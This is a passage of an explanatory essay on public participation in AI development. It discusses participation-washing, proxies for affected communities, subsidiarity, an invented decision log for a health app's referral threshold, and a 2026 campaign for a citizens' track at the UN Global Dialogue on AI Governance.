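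Another researcher used large public datasets and couldn't reach the people whose writing was in them. She wrote blog posts to tell the public about language models, but this felt "hollow" to her because she couldn't know who read them. She could imagine platforms asking each user for permission, but only the platforms could do that. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many of their interviewees' proposals depend on technology companies or regulation.

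Their study wasn't designed to find out who holds which powers inside a company, but a survey by Kallina and colleagues provides some evidence. Asked who decides how far to involve stakeholders, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics and 9% a user researcher, although user researchers are often the ones who talk to participants.

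Delgado and colleagues found a similar separation in research projects. One interviewee who worked on the algorithm said that the human–computer interaction specialists talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". These specialists can help people understand technical choices, but they may pass on some opinions more faithfully than others. It would help if the person who can change the app's threshold attended the jury and had to sign the reply.

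Legal duties may also give the people who gather input more influence. Among the survey respondents who involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements, those requirements ranked as the second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory assessment at the start of each project, requiring the company to report how it agreed the system's objective with the affected communities. An employee could then tell management that ignoring those communities is a legal risk. But a company might write the report after choosing the objective, so a regulator would need to check when the discussions took place.

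### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. This distinction makes the charge of participation-washing more precise, because an organisation can describe work or consultation as if it had given people power.

The word "participation" can be misleading. An employer told a content moderator in Ajmani and colleagues' study that the job might be slightly challenging, then had her watch gruesome videos from a war in her home country. She didn't know that her work was training an AI system. She contributed more to the system than most people at a design workshop do, but had no say in it. By contrast, a mental health specialist who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company could refuse any she found too distressing. This gave her control over her own work, though not necessarily over the product.

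People usually defend limited consultation as better than nothing. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that getting closer to what people want was still a win. A short session can correct errors. For example, health professionals noticed that the cards for the lung-disease app left out shortness of breath.

Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none. It may exploit participants, give more power to people who already dominate a group, or take the place of something better. If the health service cancels its citizens' jury because it has already held a two-hour workshop, patients may lose their say over the threshold and gain only a few corrected sentences in the app.

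The charge and the defence can both be true, because participants can correct errors without being given any power. The developer can truthfully say that patients improved the list of symptoms, but saying that they designed the app would be participation-washing if the company had already decided when the app refers people, what to do with their data and whether clinics need it. Organisers can avoid most participation-washing by stating in the invitation which decisions are open and using the same description when they publicise the result.

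### Local depth and general-purpose models

Suppose a billion people use a general-purpose model and its developer consults 1,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the share of users who hold a view to within about three percentage points, whether the model has a million users or a billion. But an average over a billion people is little help in deciding what a chatbot should tell a farmer in Kenya or a patient in a psychiatric ward. To learn that, the developer has to spend time with the people concerned, and it can't spend months with every group.

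Delgado and colleagues found that even much smaller projects dealt with this by using proxies, or substitutes, for the people affected. Some asked employees to speak for groups they resembled, although one interviewee admitted that people at a technology company are "strange in different ways". Others trained a model on participants' preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. Such a model can represent someone in thousands of decisions, but it can become outdated.

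In one project on allocating resources, many participants at first cared about access in their own neighbourhood. Comparing options led them to think about poverty and other people's needs, and their priorities were very different by the end. An interviewee compared modelling participants' values to "trying to hit a moving target". If people learned from making the comparisons, a model trained on their early answers would represent opinions they no longer held.

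An alternative is to decide each question at the level of the domain or community it affects. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argues for subsidiarity, the principle that affected communities should make decisions at the lowest possible level, within limits set by universal human rights. Global rules would set a minimum and leave other choices open. For the health app, the rules for the underlying model might forbid it from encouraging suicide anywhere. Patients and clinicians could then write rules for all mental health apps, and a region could choose its own threshold for referrals.

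In 2025, the Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in English schools. Organisers gave teachers materials to run discussions in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies writes that this changed the government's standards for generative AI in schools. His organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project, so comparing each change in the standards with the students' comments would help to check his claim.

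Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose giving communities power throughout a system's life. Citizens would help define the problem and design, build, introduce and maintain the system, with a right of veto along the way. This directly addresses the problem of late input. But the team developed the proposal in four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates, and didn't test it on a working system. One participant pointed out that monthly meetings are realistic only if the budget covers childcare and travel.

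Local decisions also work only if the model can follow them. A region can choose a 5% threshold only if the developer lets it change the setting, and a mental health rule is useless if the underlying model often fails to follow it. Organizing participation by domain makes the task manageable, but it leaves communities dependent on the firm that built the model.

### How to measure an effect

A log can connect each recommendation to a decision. It should also record what the organisation planned before it asked anyone, as in this invented log for the health app.

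| Jury's recommendation | Earlier plan | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the telephone line open | Close it after a year | Accepted | Some patients won't use the app |
| Have a doctor review every missed emergency | The same | Accepted | Already planned |
| Refer people at a 3% chance of an emergency | 8% | Changed to 5% | Too few appointments for 3% |
| Never share data with insurers | Share anonymous data | Rejected | An existing contract |

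The health service accepted two of the four recommendations in full, but one of those two changed nothing. It didn't fully accept the recommended 3% threshold, but the jury still moved the threshold considerably. A company can therefore overstate or understate a jury's influence if it reports only how many recommendations it accepted. Readers could also use the log to tell a company that ignored people from one whose plans they approved, even if the app was the same in both cases.

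OpenAI's report on public input to its Model Spec is fairly close to such a log, but it doesn't show whether the models behaved differently afterward.

Comparing a system with one built without participants' input can show whether participation changed it. Huang and colleagues trained a comparison model for their study of publicly chosen principles, and Freedman and colleagues compared kidney exchanges with and without the public's preferences. Comparing models is expensive, especially if a team trains several on each set of principles to rule out chance. Comparing thresholds is much cheaper. The health service could run the app on the same past records at 8% and 5% and count the extra referrals and the emergencies caught.

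Neither comparison shows whether participants got what they meant, which organisers can learn only by asking them about the result. Participants in the moral graph trial and users of the Habermas Machine judged only a graph or a text, and people who approve a principle may dislike what a model does with it. A stronger test would show answers from both models to the people who voted on the principles, without saying which model wrote which. If they couldn't tell the difference, or preferred the model trained without their principles, the developer would have evidence that the principles hadn't changed the model as participants intended, which a satisfaction survey would miss.

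Repeated rounds of participation can reveal problems that appear only after people have used a system. The farmers took part in a repeat round when they tried the model and sent it back for changes. Delgado and colleagues also describe a social robots project in which researchers interviewed participants, developed ideas with them and later returned to the community to check the designs. The advisory board for the psychosis project TRUSTING also had repeated chances to comment.

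Designers can check whether they understood the participants by going back to them, and can see how much the result depended on who attended by holding another round with new people. If one jury chooses a threshold of 3% and a second jury with the same evidence chooses 12%, the health service shouldn't present either number as what the public wants. None of the projects above reports using all four measures, and the log would be the easiest to add.

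### The campaign for a citizens' track

According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On the second day, researchers and civil society groups launched a campaign for a "citizens' track", which would connect local assemblies and global citizens' deliberations to such meetings.

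In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of AI governance to commit to "docking points", places in the official process where they would hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations. Examples in his submission to the UN include public input before officials settle the agenda and time for a global citizens' assembly at the main meeting. Davies also wants the UN to track how public input affects the discussions and report back to the people who provided it. Affected communities would help check whether governments keep their commitments on AI.

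A government's promise to consider an assembly's recommendations and reply to them would create a duty to answer, but it wouldn't oblige the government to follow them. The government could listen to the assembly, explain why it disagrees and continue as planned. That would still be better than silence, because the assembly could challenge the explanation. The promise would be easier to enforce if it set a deadline for replies and named the official responsible.

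The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is still at an early stage. At the end of July, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The organisers hope that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the next UN Dialogue, and in September the campaign held workshops to design materials for them. The organisers have also collected more than 80 case studies of participation in AI. These show that many groups are willing to try it, but a case study written by organisers may not establish what changed.

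Even with docking points, an assembly's recommendation would still have to reach the governments and companies that can act on it, because the UN Dialogue doesn't train models or buy health apps. If an assembly in Uganda wants chatbots to stop storing conversations about suicide, it needs a reply from its own government and from the company that stores those conversations, and the company has not promised to attend.
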